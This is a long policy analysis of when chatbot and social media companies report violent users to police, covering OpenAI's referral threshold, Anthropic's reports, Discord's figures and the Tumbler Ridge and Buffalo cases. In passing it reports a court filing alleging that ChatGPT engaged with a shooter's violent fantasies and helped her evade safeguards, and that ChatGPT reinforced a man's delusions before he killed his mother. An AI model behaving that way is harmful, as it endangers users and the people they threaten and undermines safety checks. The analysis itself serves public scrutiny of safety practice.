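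A better test would give the warning to a random selection of the users who seem fixated on violence, then compare how many in each group return to the subject over the following months. Nobody yet knows whether the warning helps, so withholding it is defensible even though some of these users might be dangerous. OpenAI could exclude everyone flagged as high-risk.

### Telling parents or a trusted contact

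The notice to parents comes closest to filling the gap that a ban leaves, because it informs someone who can search a bedroom or lock up a gun. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off*, reported the change on 18 July. Linking accounts doesn't let parents read their teenager's conversations, so they may learn that something violent came up but not whether it was a short story or a plan, though they can ask. OpenAI is also working on a notice for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, but had not introduced it when it announced the pauses in October.

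Neither parental controls nor these notices existed when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar. She was 18 at the time of the attack, so she may still have been a minor in June 2025. Her family already knew about her mental health problems, but from a notice they would also have learned that she was talking about mass shootings. That would have given them a reason to keep guns out of the house, though it is impossible to say whether they would have acted on it.

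Adults have no equivalent. OpenAI has not extended the trusted contact feature to threats against other people. Extending it would be risky because users often live with the people they trust, and sometimes want to hurt them. The man who killed his mother after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions might well have named her as his contact. A short notice containing none of the chat could have sent her to his room to ask what was wrong, unaware that she was in danger. Reviewers would have to check that the contact was not the target before sending a notice, and often they wouldn't be able to tell from the conversation.

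## The threshold for telling the police

A company's referral threshold is the level of risk at which its own rules call for a report to the police. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 post on community safety that it reports a user if the messages point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It has no procedure for alerting anyone but the police when an adult seems likely to hurt someone else.

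OpenAI can act before it is certain because the threshold requires only a "risk", and the words "to others" exclude suicide. The words "imminent" and "credible" exclude far more people, and a user can easily meet one of these two conditions without the other.

### What "credible" and "imminent" require

A threat is credible if there is good reason to believe that the user means it and could carry it out. Months of messages may be strong evidence of intent, but they are usually weaker evidence of ability. Ability matters a great deal for a bomb threat, because few people know how to build a bomb, but it hardly matters for a threat to use a kitchen knife.

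OpenAI hasn't said whether an "imminent" attack means one within hours, days or weeks, though the answer would decide many cases. The cases below are invented.

| Case | Credible? | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| A man writes that he will stab his brother tonight. He has written this most Fridays for a year, and on Saturdays the two of them watch football. | Doubtful | Yes, if he means it |
| A woman has bought a rifle and noted her ex-husband's shifts. She says she will shoot him if she loses a custody hearing in four months. | Yes | No |
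| A man writes that he is parked outside his manager's house with a loaded gun. | Yes, unless he is lying | Yes |
| A user writes that politicians will all hang one day. | No | No |

Read literally, OpenAI's rule clearly covers only the man in the car. The woman with the rifle has a target, a weapon and a date, but the rule leaves her out because the date is too far away. A threat assessor would presumably want to hear about her now, while there is still time to intervene.

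It still makes sense to consider how soon a user might attack, because many plans fade and a company that waits may never need to send police to the user's door. Suppose one user has a 10% chance of attacking someone over the next year, spread evenly across the year, and another has a 1% chance of attacking someone this week and none after that. The first user's risk this week is only about 0.2%, a fifth of the second's, so a test of imminence ranks the second user higher, even though the first is ten times as likely to attack someone over the year. That ranking makes sense if the company can check on the first user again next week, but it usually can't once it has banned him. A test of imminence therefore fits badly with a policy of banning people as soon as they break the rules on violence.

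One lawsuit against OpenAI describes a danger that may have been credible but not yet imminent. According to Hoodline (2026), a plaintiff known as Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated a user's account in August 2025, that human reviewers then restored it, and that nobody warned the user's potential targets. Doe reports sending the company a formal notice of abuse that November, copying the San Francisco police and the FBI, and says OpenAI acknowledged it but did not follow up. According to the complaint, police arrested the user in January 2026 on four felony charges, including armed assault and making a bomb threat.

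If the complaint is accurate, the user was free for about five months after the deactivation, and a reviewer in August might have had no reason to expect violence that week. The notice in November should have changed the assessment, because it gave OpenAI evidence from a person outside the chat, which reviewers rarely have. Two agencies already had the notice, so a referral at that point would not have been the first warning, but it could have given them the logs.

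### How OpenAI loosened its criteria

In her February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible". The new criteria cover users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. She didn't say that the old criteria had required all three, but the change suggests that reviewers had been giving them a lot of weight.

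The revision makes sense because people who plan violence have no particular reason to tell a chatbot everything. They can ask ChatGPT to role-play a massacre without giving an address. Van Rootselaar's account seems to have been such a case in June 2025, with a long fixation but no known target or date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer it to the police.

This is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", which OpenAI kept, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. If the June account now qualifies, OpenAI's staff either use "imminent" to cover many months or treat an unknown date as one that could be soon. The April post suggests the second, since it refers to cases where there "may still be potential risk of imminent and credible violence". That is a much lower threshold than an imminent and credible risk, because almost anyone who talks at length about wanting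 to kill people presents a potential risk of imminent violence.

OpenAI's actual threshold depends on the "structured criteria" its specialists use to rate a case, which the company hasn't published. It may worry that dangerous users would learn to stay just below the threshold. That is a fair reason to keep the scoring secret, but not the list of factors. Threat assessors have published warning signs for decades, and the signs are still useful, partly because people fixated on violence often can't help talking about it.

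The letter is also vague about when the criteria changed. If outside experts helped to refine them "several months ago", as O'Leary wrote, at least part of the revision came before the shooting on 10 February. A company that loosens its criteria can also apply them to accounts it has already banned. O'Leary didn't mention any such review, and wrote only about what would happen if OpenAI discovered the account "today". If the looser criteria were in place by, say, December 2025, a review of that year's bans for violence might have led OpenAI to report the June account to the police before the attack. OpenAI could clear this up by saying when the criteria changed and whether anyone reviewed old cases.

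### The promises to Canada

At the request of Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the country's police forces so that referrals reach them quickly. Its report about the Brazilian farmer, by contrast, went first to the FBI and then to a ministry in Brasília. Each office on such a route has to read the case, decide that it is serious and find the right person to send it to. A direct contact removes some of those steps and lets the receiving officer phone back with questions.

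O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts on the criteria for referral, including how it assesses imminent and credible risk, and on openness about its reports to the police. This second promise may matter more in the long run. She also offered to help bring other companies together to agree on good practice for referrals. If they did agree, a user's chance of being reported would depend less on which chatbot he had chosen. The referral total that OpenAI published in October had no figure for Canada, so Canadians can't yet tell from it how often the company now contacts their police.

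### What a count of referrals can show

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. At that pace, it would make more than 800 in a year. This estimate is based on a single quarter, and one alarming news story could raise or lower the number by changing how users or reviewers behave.

The total would be more informative alongside an earlier one, but even a clear rise could have several causes. Suppose OpenAI had made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025. Looser criteria could explain the tenfold increase, but so could better software, a larger review team, more users, or more people bringing violent thoughts to ChatGPT. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the software flagged and how many cases reviewers escalated. Two hundred police referrals would be half of the users specialists examined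 if there were 400 of them, but 1% if there were 20,000.

Outcomes are hard to interpret. If the police had found a weapon and a plan in 100 of the 200 cases, that would suggest that many users just below the threshold were dangerous too and that OpenAI should be reporting more of them, though the company might take it as proof that its threshold was right. If the police had found a real plan in only two cases, the threshold might be too low, or finding those two might have been worth 198 wasted visits. Nobody can judge this without knowing what the visits were like, because a short conversation on a doorstep does much less harm than 54 days in custody.

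According to Rijo, OpenAI didn't say how many of the referrals concerned threats to particular people and how many concerned broader plots. To support its claim to be disrupting plots, OpenAI cited only the Brazilian farmer's arrest and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Police should hear about stalking because it can end in murder, but two examples chosen by OpenAI are weak evidence for a claim about more than 200 cases.

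OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may fill some of the gaps. The company says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, with anonymised examples, new safeguards, policy changes and "relevant data". It hasn't promised a count of referrals by country. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, so if it includes quarterly totals, readers will be able to compare the 200 with the following quarter's total. They won't be able to measure the effect of the looser criteria unless OpenAI also publishes figures for 2025, because it had already adopted those criteria by February.

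### Anthropic's permission to report

Anthropic's published wording is weaker than OpenAI's. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, summarises it as allowing the company to give user information to law enforcement in emergencies that involve a risk of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI would break its own rule if it concluded that a risk was imminent and credible and didn't tell the police. Anthropic's wording only permits disclosure, so the company could stay silent in the same case without breaking its policy.

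In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides whether to report a user, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall short of it. The company is no more specific about organised misuse, such as fraud and hacking operations. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It publishes reports on government requests for user data, but doesn't appear to publish how many users it reports on its own initiative.

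Most of what is known about Anthropic's practice comes from police files. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reviewed police records from 2026 and found at least nine reports from Anthropic to the city's police about threats to its executives and employees. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (Focal News, 2026) summarises the findings. In five of the nine cases, the user had made the threat in a conversation with Claude or with customer support. Anthropic gave the police identifying details in all five, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

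In June a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund from Anthropic wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. He had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app and couldn't get past the support chatbot to a human. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and told the police he believed the threat was credible, though he also pointed out that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later admitted writing the message and said the company had done what it was supposed to do. He also said he still uses Claude and that Anthropic never removed him. Anthropic reported this man but apparently left his account open, whereas OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar without reporting her.

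The background check also matters because the employee looked beyond the chat. Criminal records are often public in the United States, so a company that knows a user's real name can sometimes test whether a threat is credible before it contacts the police. It is unclear whether Anthropic does this when the person under threat is a stranger.

On 29 July another user told Claude they were taking 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, to the San Francisco office that afternoon, and demanded that Claude call 911. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the message the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police said the offices were closed for the week and that he didn't consider the threat credible, since no attack had taken place.

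His reasoning shows how a late report undermines a test of imminence. The user had made an imminent threat, naming a specific afternoon, but that afternoon was over by the time Anthropic contacted the police. A day later, the main evidence against the threat was that it had not come true. If the user had meant it and the offices had been full, the report would have come too late to help.

### A rifle and a summary

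Anthropic acted more slowly in the August case. On a Friday afternoon, a user wrote that he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Brinsa notes that Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. Police had not arrested him when the site first reported the case on 4 September.

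The employee who spoke to the police said he wasn't worried for his own safety, but that the company takes threats seriously and wanted a record of the incident. That is a sensible reason to report, because officers would already have the man's name if he turned up at the office in November. But believing that someone is about to be killed is a different reason, and a single threshold can't serve both purposes. A company could separate the two by telling the police which kind of report it is making.

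Common Dreams objected that Anthropic had told the police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but had not given them transcripts of the chats, which would have let officers judge the threat for themselves. This is a good objection, because the man's reported words concerned a rifle and one executive, while the company's description concerned everyone who worked there. He may have written other messages that justified the broader description, but officers with only a summary can't check. Withholding the transcripts does protect the rest of what he told Claude, which may have been private and irrelevant, but Anthropic could have handed over only the threatening messages and the replies around them.

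### The bomb threat from Namyangju

In late 2026, a single angry message to Claude set off a large police response in South Korea. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that a man in his forties from Namyangju, a city near Seoul, disliked one of Claude's answers on 24 November (김, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*). He wrote that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives by freight.

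Anthropic immediately passed the message and his details to the FBI, which asked South Korea's national police for help. Korean officers identified him using his internet address and other details. At about 11 a.m. on 2 December they went to his flat, with a special operations unit standing by. They found no explosives. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke. The police decided he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot.

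The police had not formally booked him, 林 and 杨 add. The Korean broadcaster MBC reported that they were still studying whether the message met the standard for punishment, because he had typed it to an AI rather than posting it publicly. Prosecutors in Florida face a similar question over the woman who threatened a sheriff's office in a chat with Claude.

This threat looks weak under OpenAI's published test because the man gave no date, mentioned no materials, and was on the other side of the Pacific. The part about freight is the most worrying, since he could send a parcel without travelling himself. Someone in San Francisco had no way of knowing whether he had explosives at home, but the Korean police found out in one visit. That is the best argument for reporting threats that are probably empty. The obvious drawback is that armed police came to the flat of a man who had sworn at a chatbot.

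Eight days passed between the message and the visit. If Anthropic did act at once, nearly all of that time went to routing the report through the FBI and finding the man's address. A person with a bomb ready could have mailed it within the hour. The international route therefore suits plans that take weeks better than the imminent dangers that companies say they reserve it for. Direct contacts like those OpenAI promised to Canada would help most in countries that now receive reports second-hand.

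### Whether threats to the company get special treatment

The San Francisco files suggest that Anthropic readily reports threats against its own people, including some that its security staff don't believe. The files can't show whether it treats threats against other people differently, because they came from one police department, in the city where Anthropic has its headquarters, and all nine reports concerned threats to the company. A report about a man in Ohio who wanted to kill his wife would have gone to a different department. The Florida case shows that Anthropic does report some threats against people outside the company, but nobody has published a list of the threats it decided not to report.

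Anthropic does, however, appear to have a separate process for people who concern its security staff. The American Prospect says the company routinely reports threats to police departments across the country, and quotes it telling The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". People can stay on that list for months, and security staff were already tracking several of those involved in incidents that Anthropic reported. Corporate security departments have worked this way for years, and the approach is close to what threat assessors recommend. Users who talk about killing a relative or a classmate may simply be banned, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described a similar process for them.

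However, the spokesperson attributed the August report to the company's safeguards process, and Anthropic's reviewers in the Florida case were also part of that process. Safeguards staff may apply the same test to everyone and also pass threats against the company to security. The two sets of cases fit either arrangement.

A company has some good reasons to report threats against itself more readily than threats against others. It is the victim, and any victim may call the police without first proving that the danger is real. It also owes its employees a safe place to work. And there is some real danger. Brinsa recounts that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. Finally, a threat typed into a company's own support chat reaches the people it is aimed at and may well frighten them, whereas a neighbour whom a user threatens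 in a conversation with Claude will probably never know.

But that last point also supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic can close an office or hire more guards, and it knew in July that the building was empty. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic's staff used alerts from the monitoring service Samdesk to bring an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. The neighbour can't take any precautions, because only the user and the company know about the threat, so he needs the report more than Anthropic does. If a doubtful threat against Amodei justifies calling the police, it is hard to see why a threat against the neighbour should need stronger evidence.

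One police department can easily handle nine reports in most of a year, but if Anthropic treated every doubtful threat against anyone the same way, the number could be hundreds of times higher. Many of the people reported would be like the man in Namyangju. A higher threshold for threats to outsiders might therefore be defensible as a way to ration police time. It would be easier to defend if Anthropic admitted to it and said what the two thresholds were.

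### What other companies publish

OpenAI applies a different test when the police contact it first. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI (2026) will release data without a warrant or other legal order if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. Officers must also explain why they don't have time to get a legal order. The policy doesn't use the words "imminent" or "credible", but an emergency that leaves no time to get a warrant is effectively imminent.

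Google, Meta and Microsoft each have a general rule about when to tell the police, which predates their chatbots. Google's is in its policy on government requests, Meta's in its rules on violence and incitement, and Microsoft's in its privacy statement. The table gives the three rules as they stood in 2025.

| Company | What the rule says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its own initiative | It notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | How soon "imminent" is, and how staff rate a case |
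| OpenAI, when police ask | It may release data to prevent death or serious physical injury in an emergency | How much evidence of the emergency the police must supply |
| Anthropic | It may release data in an emergency that involves a risk of death or serious physical injury | Who decides, how quickly, and on what evidence |
| Google | It may give data to an agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent death or serious physical harm | When it would report a Gemini user without a request |
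| Meta | It works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety | How this applies to private chats with Meta AI |
| Microsoft | It may disclose data to help prevent loss of life or serious injury | When it would report a Copilot user without a request |

Of the referral rules in the table, only OpenAI's lists imminence as a condition. Microsoft's and Meta's rules would therefore make it easier to report the woman with the rifle and the custody hearing. In practice, OpenAI may well report more people like her, because it says it looks for them and has loosened its criteria. A company with a broader rule can't use it unless someone there reads the conversation.

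OpenAI's two rules also differ in whether the user is told. When a government demands data, the company tells the user before handing it over, unless the law forbids this or notice could be dangerous. It has made no such promise about referrals. Advance notice of a referral would often be reckless, since it could prompt a dangerous person to act sooner or hide a weapon. The case for withholding notice is weaker once the police have visited and found nothing, and OpenAI could then tell the user what it had sent them. It already gives delayed notice after some government requests, such as when a court's secrecy order expires.

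## How social media platforms handle the same problem

Social networks had to decide when to call the police long before chatbots existed, and they relied on users to spot many of the threats. In September 2017, a man in Mississippi found a comment on one of his YouTube videos from someone who said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". He reported it to YouTube, which removed it, and to the FBI, whose agents interviewed him the next day. The commenter had used the name Nikolas Cruz, but the FBI failed to identify him. Five months later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

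The investigation failed, but a stranger had noticed the threat without any detection software, taken it seriously and told both the company and the authorities. Normally, no stranger sees a conversation with ChatGPT. The table compares four kinds of message by who could notice a threat. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message.

| | Public post | Private message | End-to-end encrypted message | Chatbot conversation |
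|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it first | Followers and strangers | The recipient | The recipient | Only software |
| Who can report it | Anyone who sees it | The recipient | The recipient | Nobody, unless the user shows it to someone |
| What the company can scan | All of it | All of it, if it chooses to | Account details, but not the text | All of it, including the chatbot's replies |
| Who is likeliest to alert the police | A reader | The recipient | The recipient | The company |

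Readers who know the writer may also judge a threat better than a moderator can. A classmate may know that the writer's father keeps guns, or that the alarming line comes from a song. But these readers can also stay silent out of loyalty, or report a harmless post to get the writer banned.

Platforms also receive far more reports than they could pass to the police. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, has more than 90 million daily users. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received 34.3 million reports in the year to March 2026, not counting spam. About 11.1 million were about harassment and bullying, the category that includes threats against individuals, and 3 million were about violent and graphic content. Some reports came from Discord's own detection, and one incident can produce many reports.

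### Referral rules and how often companies use them

The next table lists six platforms' rules for reporting a user to the police without being asked. Discord's rule comes from its 2026 report, and the others are as of 2025.

| Company | When it tells the police, or may do so |
|---|---|
| Meta | When it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety |
| Discord | When it finds a credible threat of death or serious injury that the police must know about to prevent it |
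| Snap | When content appears to involve an imminent threat to life, such as a school shooting or bomb threat |
| Reddit | When disclosure is necessary to prevent imminent and serious bodily harm |
| Twitch | When disclosure would protect the safety of users or others |
| Roblox | When disclosure would protect people's safety |

Under Snap's and Reddit's rules, as under OpenAI's, whether staff report a user to the police depends on whether the harm is imminent. Discord's staff instead have to consider whether the police need the information to prevent the harm. That test would cover the earlier example of the woman with the rifle and the custody hearing. Twitch's and Roblox's wording would permit almost any report about a dangerous person, so it is a poor guide to when their staff would make one.

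Discord made 178 "proactive disclosures", its term for referrals, in the year to March 2026. OpenAI made more than that in the third quarter of 2026, but ChatGPT has far more users. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about one referral a year per million weekly users. Discord made about two per million daily users, and its rate would be closer to OpenAI's if it counted weekly users. The similar rates don't show that the companies apply similar thresholds, because Discord's rule doesn't exclude suicide. Some of its disclosures may concern people who were a danger only to themselves, and OpenAI doesn't refer people to the police for that reason.

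The two companies differ much more in how often police ask them for emergency data. Discord received 1,711 emergency requests in that year and supplied data in response to 1,045 of them, or 61%. OpenAI received 38 in the year to June 2026. Police asked Discord for emergency data nearly ten times as often as Discord volunteered it. OpenAI, by contrast, made over 200 referrals in one quarter after receiving 28 emergency requests in the previous six months.

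Part of this must be because police have had longer to learn about Discord. But Discord users can also see each other's threats, while ChatGPT users normally can't see each other's conversations. If someone on Discord says he will shoot up a school, another user can send the police a screenshot that includes his username, so the police know which account to ask about.

(Officers submit these requests through an online portal, and Discord's *How We Enforce Rules* tells them to verify a government email address first. In 2022 news reports described hackers obtaining user data from several technology companies by sending fake emergency requests from hacked police accounts, which an email check alone wouldn't stop.)

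Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* report has included emergency requests since 2016, along with the number of accounts involved and the share of requests that led Meta to disclose data. Like OpenAI's figures, these cover only government requests.

Discord also routinely bans users without referring them to the police. It permanently disabled 254,155 accounts over violent and graphic content and 35,102 over violent extremism, a total of about 1,600 for each proactive disclosure. Many of those users had probably shared gory videos or propaganda without threatening anyone, so the ratio doesn't necessarily mean that Discord refers too few people. Discord also breaks down its appeals by category, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does for its bans. Users won 6,266 of 81,642 appeals over violent and graphic content, but only 31 of 28,410 over violent extremism. The low success rate for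 extremism appeals could mean that Discord makes very few mistakes in that category or that its reviewers rarely change their minds.

### A longer conversation, with replies

People who post threats in public usually want a reaction, so many of the threats moderators read are bravado. Chatbot users have no audience to impress and may talk about harming someone for months, but their chats also include passing moods they would never have posted.

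Chatbot conversations differ from those on social media mainly in that the company's own product writes half of each one. Associated Press' *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports allegations in a court filing that ChatGPT engaged with Jesse Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies and helped her evade safeguards. Police can investigate a Discord user who does something similar as a possible accomplice, but Discord can't control what its users say to each other the way OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT.

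This also gives a chatbot company a conflict of interest. A conversation that Discord sends to the police mostly exposes the conduct of its users, while one that OpenAI sends may show ChatGPT encouraging the user. OpenAI therefore has a reason to leave out ChatGPT's replies, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says it did. Requiring referrals to include the replies around each threatening message would largely remove the problem.

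Private messages on social media are more like chatbot conversations than public posts are. A direct message may have only one reader, who could be a frightened former girlfriend or a friend who approves of the plan. Encrypted services such as WhatsApp can't scan the text of messages, but when a recipient reports someone, WhatsApp receives that person's last few messages and a moderator can read them. A chatbot company has access to more of its users' messages than WhatsApp does, but fewer people are in a position to report threats to it.

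The categories also overlap within a single app. WhatsApp users can talk to Meta AI, and Meta can read those messages but not users' messages to friends. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025, so other members of a chat can see a threat and report it.

### The Buffalo diary

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and injured three others. He had spent months recording his plans in a diary on Discord. BTPM (2022), a public broadcaster in western New York, reported a Discord spokesperson's statement that the diary was on a private server, which is a space that a user sets up and invites others to join. Discord said that nobody else had seen the diary until about 30 minutes before the attack, when he invited a small group to read it.

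New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated at the governor's request. Her staff reviewed thousands of pages of documents and social media content, as well as several platforms' internal policies (Amsterdam News, 2022). Her *Investigative Report on the role of online platforms* (2022) traces how the shooter was radicalised online and how he planned and publicised the attack. James put most of the blame for his radicalisation on fringe sites such as 4chan. She concluded that he could "correctly expect that his manifesto and video would be widely shared" (ASIS, *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*).

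A separate problem is who could have read the plan in time. He wrote in the diary about choosing the supermarket, visiting it in March and buying equipment, so a threat assessor would have found a target, means and preparation in one place. He also wrote that in June 2021 he had told his school he wanted to commit a murder-suicide. Police had taken him for a psychiatric evaluation, and he was released after insisting that it was a joke. In the diary he admitted that it hadn't been. Discord's computers stored that admission, the fact the police most needed, in readable form for months.

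Discord usually learns of threats from its users, but he was the only one in the server until he invited others about half an hour before the shooting. In that time, they had to open a very long document, understand that it was real and work out whom to call. None of them is known to have alerted the police before the shooting began.

In all these respects the diary resembles a chatbot conversation more than a social media post. If he had typed the same entries into ChatGPT or Claude under today's systems, classifiers would have scored them as he wrote. Reviewers might still have missed his entries among many false flags, or read them and decided that an attack was not yet imminent. But they would have had a chance to discover the plan, whereas on Discord in 2022 apparently nobody would have learned of it unless he revealed it. The public's discomfort with chatbot companies reading "diaries"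 has to be weighed against this case, in which a diary was the best evidence anyone had.

### What Discord, Roblox and Reddit held on the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, with conspiracy to murder a person in a foreign country. The FBI alleges that he advised and encouraged Van Rootselaar before the Tumbler Ridge attack. *Arrest in Tumbler Ridge shooting raises questions about Discord's role in massacre* (Ghobrial, 2026) reports that the two had met online about three years earlier and that, according to investigators, their Discord conversations began to escalate six months before the attack. They exchanged thousands of messages. In one, Van Rootselaar allegedly discussed carrying out "the deadliest school shooting in all of Canadian history". In another, she wrote that she wanted to avoid a school shooting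 but that there were "so many reasons why it's ideal". At one point Bryant suggested finding a way to delete everything.

These messages to a friend are more specific than anything she is known to have told ChatGPT before OpenAI banned her in June 2025. They name a type of target. According to *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (Shen, 2026), the pair also discussed tactics, locations and weapons, and she tried to livestream the murders on Twitch. The friend was allegedly helping her, so he could not be relied on to report her.

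Discord told Ghobrial that the conversation was in one-to-one direct messages and that "we don't proactively scan every private message", which leaves open the possibility that it scans some. Discord reported the messages to the RCMP after the attack. OpenAI read the attacker's messages and decided not to call the police, whereas nobody at Discord seems to have read the more alarming messages there before the attack. It would be odd to criticize only OpenAI, since that would discourage other companies from reviewing users' messages.

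The dates limit what a police referral from OpenAI could have achieved. Six months before the attack was August 2025, about two months after the ban. If OpenAI had contacted the RCMP in June and officers had obtained her Discord messages then, they would not have found the later planning. They might still have found earlier messages to Bryant, or watched her closely enough to hear about the plan once it developed.

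The companies' statements and news reports allow a rough account of what each one held.

| Company | What it held | Known action before the attack | Action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Thousands of messages, many about the attack | None | Reported the messages to the RCMP |
| Roblox | A game about shooting people in a mall | None | Removed the account and its content on 11 February |
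| Reddit | Posts about drugs and mental health, and a firing-range video | None | No public statement found in news coverage |
| YouTube | Videos with titles about guns | None | Removed the account |
| OpenAI | Months of violent messages | Banned the first account without a referral | Gave the police the second account |

The Roblox game let players shoot other characters in a shopping mall. 404 Media's *Tumbler Ridge Shooter Created Mall Shooting Simulator in Roblox* first reported the game, and Roblox confirmed it. Members of an outside internet forum had already found it, according to PC Gamer's *Tumbler Ridge mass murderer once created a mass shooting game in Roblox*. Roblox told The Independent that people could reach the game only through a separate app for game developers, and that it had seven visits, some of which may have been the shooter's own.

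So almost nobody could have reported the game, although it was on a platform with a huge audience. Roblox stores the games that people build, so it could in principle have examined this one, but its statements to the press describe only what it did after the attack. The game alone would also have been weak evidence, because shooting games are among the most popular in the world and teenagers build tasteless ones without wanting to hurt anybody. It is more worrying when considered with the mall attack that Van Rootselaar role-played with ChatGPT in May 2025 and her undated statement about West Edmonton Mall, but neither Roblox nor OpenAI could see what she had done on the other's platform.

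Her Reddit posts were visible to more people but less obviously dangerous. In one, no longer on the site, she listed several mental health diagnoses and wrote that she had burnt her house down after taking psychedelic mushrooms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* (2026). ABC17 News found that a user whose name and activity matched hers had posted a 2023 video of someone using a gun at a firing range. Many Canadians shoot legally, and people often write about a diagnosis on Reddit to look for support, so moderators who reported every post like these would be contacting the police constantly.

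Herberhold (2026), in *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*, found many "pathway behaviours" in the attacker's online record, steps that threat assessors associate with a move towards violence. Researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors extremism, described a fascination with violence and weapons across YouTube, Reddit and a forum for videos of people dying. The Tyee (2026) reports that some of her accounts dated from 2019, when she was 11 or 12. Herberhold and the ADL researchers already knew her name and could search for every account linked to it, but no company had that combined view before the attack.

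The police had the most useful missing information. The RCMP had once confiscated one of the guns in the FBI's complaint, an SKS rifle. An officer who knew that and had also read the Discord messages would have had strong reason to act.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Technology companies cooperate against terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic, Roblox, Snap and TikTok joined that year, and X left. Five members offer AI services, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

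One of GIFCT's tools is a shared database of hashes. When a member finds an attacker's video, for example, it can add the hash, and other members can check uploads against it. Each company decides what to do about a match. The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, of which 46,280 were labeled for the Buffalo attack. GIFCT names Google, Microsoft, Discord and Twitch among the companies that use the database or are connecting to it, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A chatbot company could use it to notice that someone had uploaded an attacker's manifesto, though criminology students also upload manifestos. Members don't exchange user data through the database.

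GIFCT's Incident Response Framework begins when members tell each other about a real-world attack. GIFCT then decides whether to activate one of three responses. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material made by the attacker, such as a livestream, and lets members share hashes of it. A Digital Footprint Incident is for attackers who left a large online trail but no footage. An Incident Advisory covers events where the facts are still unclear. In 2025, members discussed 113 incidents and GIFCT activated the framework 14 times.

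GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists an activation for Buffalo on the day of the shooting and an Incident Advisory for Tumbler Ridge on 11 February 2026, the day after that attack and the same day Roblox removed Van Rootselaar's account. The system can slow the spread of a killer's video, which matters because the Buffalo gunman counted on having viewers, but it does not warn one company about a living person whom another has just banned.

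Lantern is a program that lets technology companies share information about accounts involved in online child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against such exploitation, launched it in November 2023 with companies including Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox, Snap and Twitch. If one company bans an adult for trying to groom children, it can share signals such as his username or email address so that the others can look for him on their own services. A signal is a reason to investigate, and each company must find a breach of its own rules before acting.

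OpenAI hosted the Tech Coalition's annual hackathon at its San Francisco headquarters, according to the coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), and says it works with the coalition on child protection. It is unclear whether OpenAI also exchanges signals through Lantern.

With a version of Lantern for violence, OpenAI could have told Discord in June 2025 that it had banned the holder of a particular email address over violent content. If Van Rootselaar had used the same address on Discord, its staff would have had one account to check instead of 90 million daily users, and could have kept checking it as the conversations with Bryant grew worse. Checking one account would also have been less intrusive than scanning everyone's private messages.

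Sharing warnings could harm people whom the first company had misjudged. In the earlier worked example, about 12 of every 13 people left on the list after human review were harmless. If OpenAI shared such a list with five other companies, strangers at all five could read the messages of a novelist wrongly flagged for dark fiction, and she might lose several accounts over one mistake. She would also struggle to appeal, because she might never learn where the warning came from. A second company can often confirm a report of child abuse images by looking at the file, but a judgement that someone seems dangerous is much harder to check. Any such scheme should therefore cover only the few cases that specialists have escalated, give each warning an expiry date and require companies to withdraw it if the user wins an appeal.

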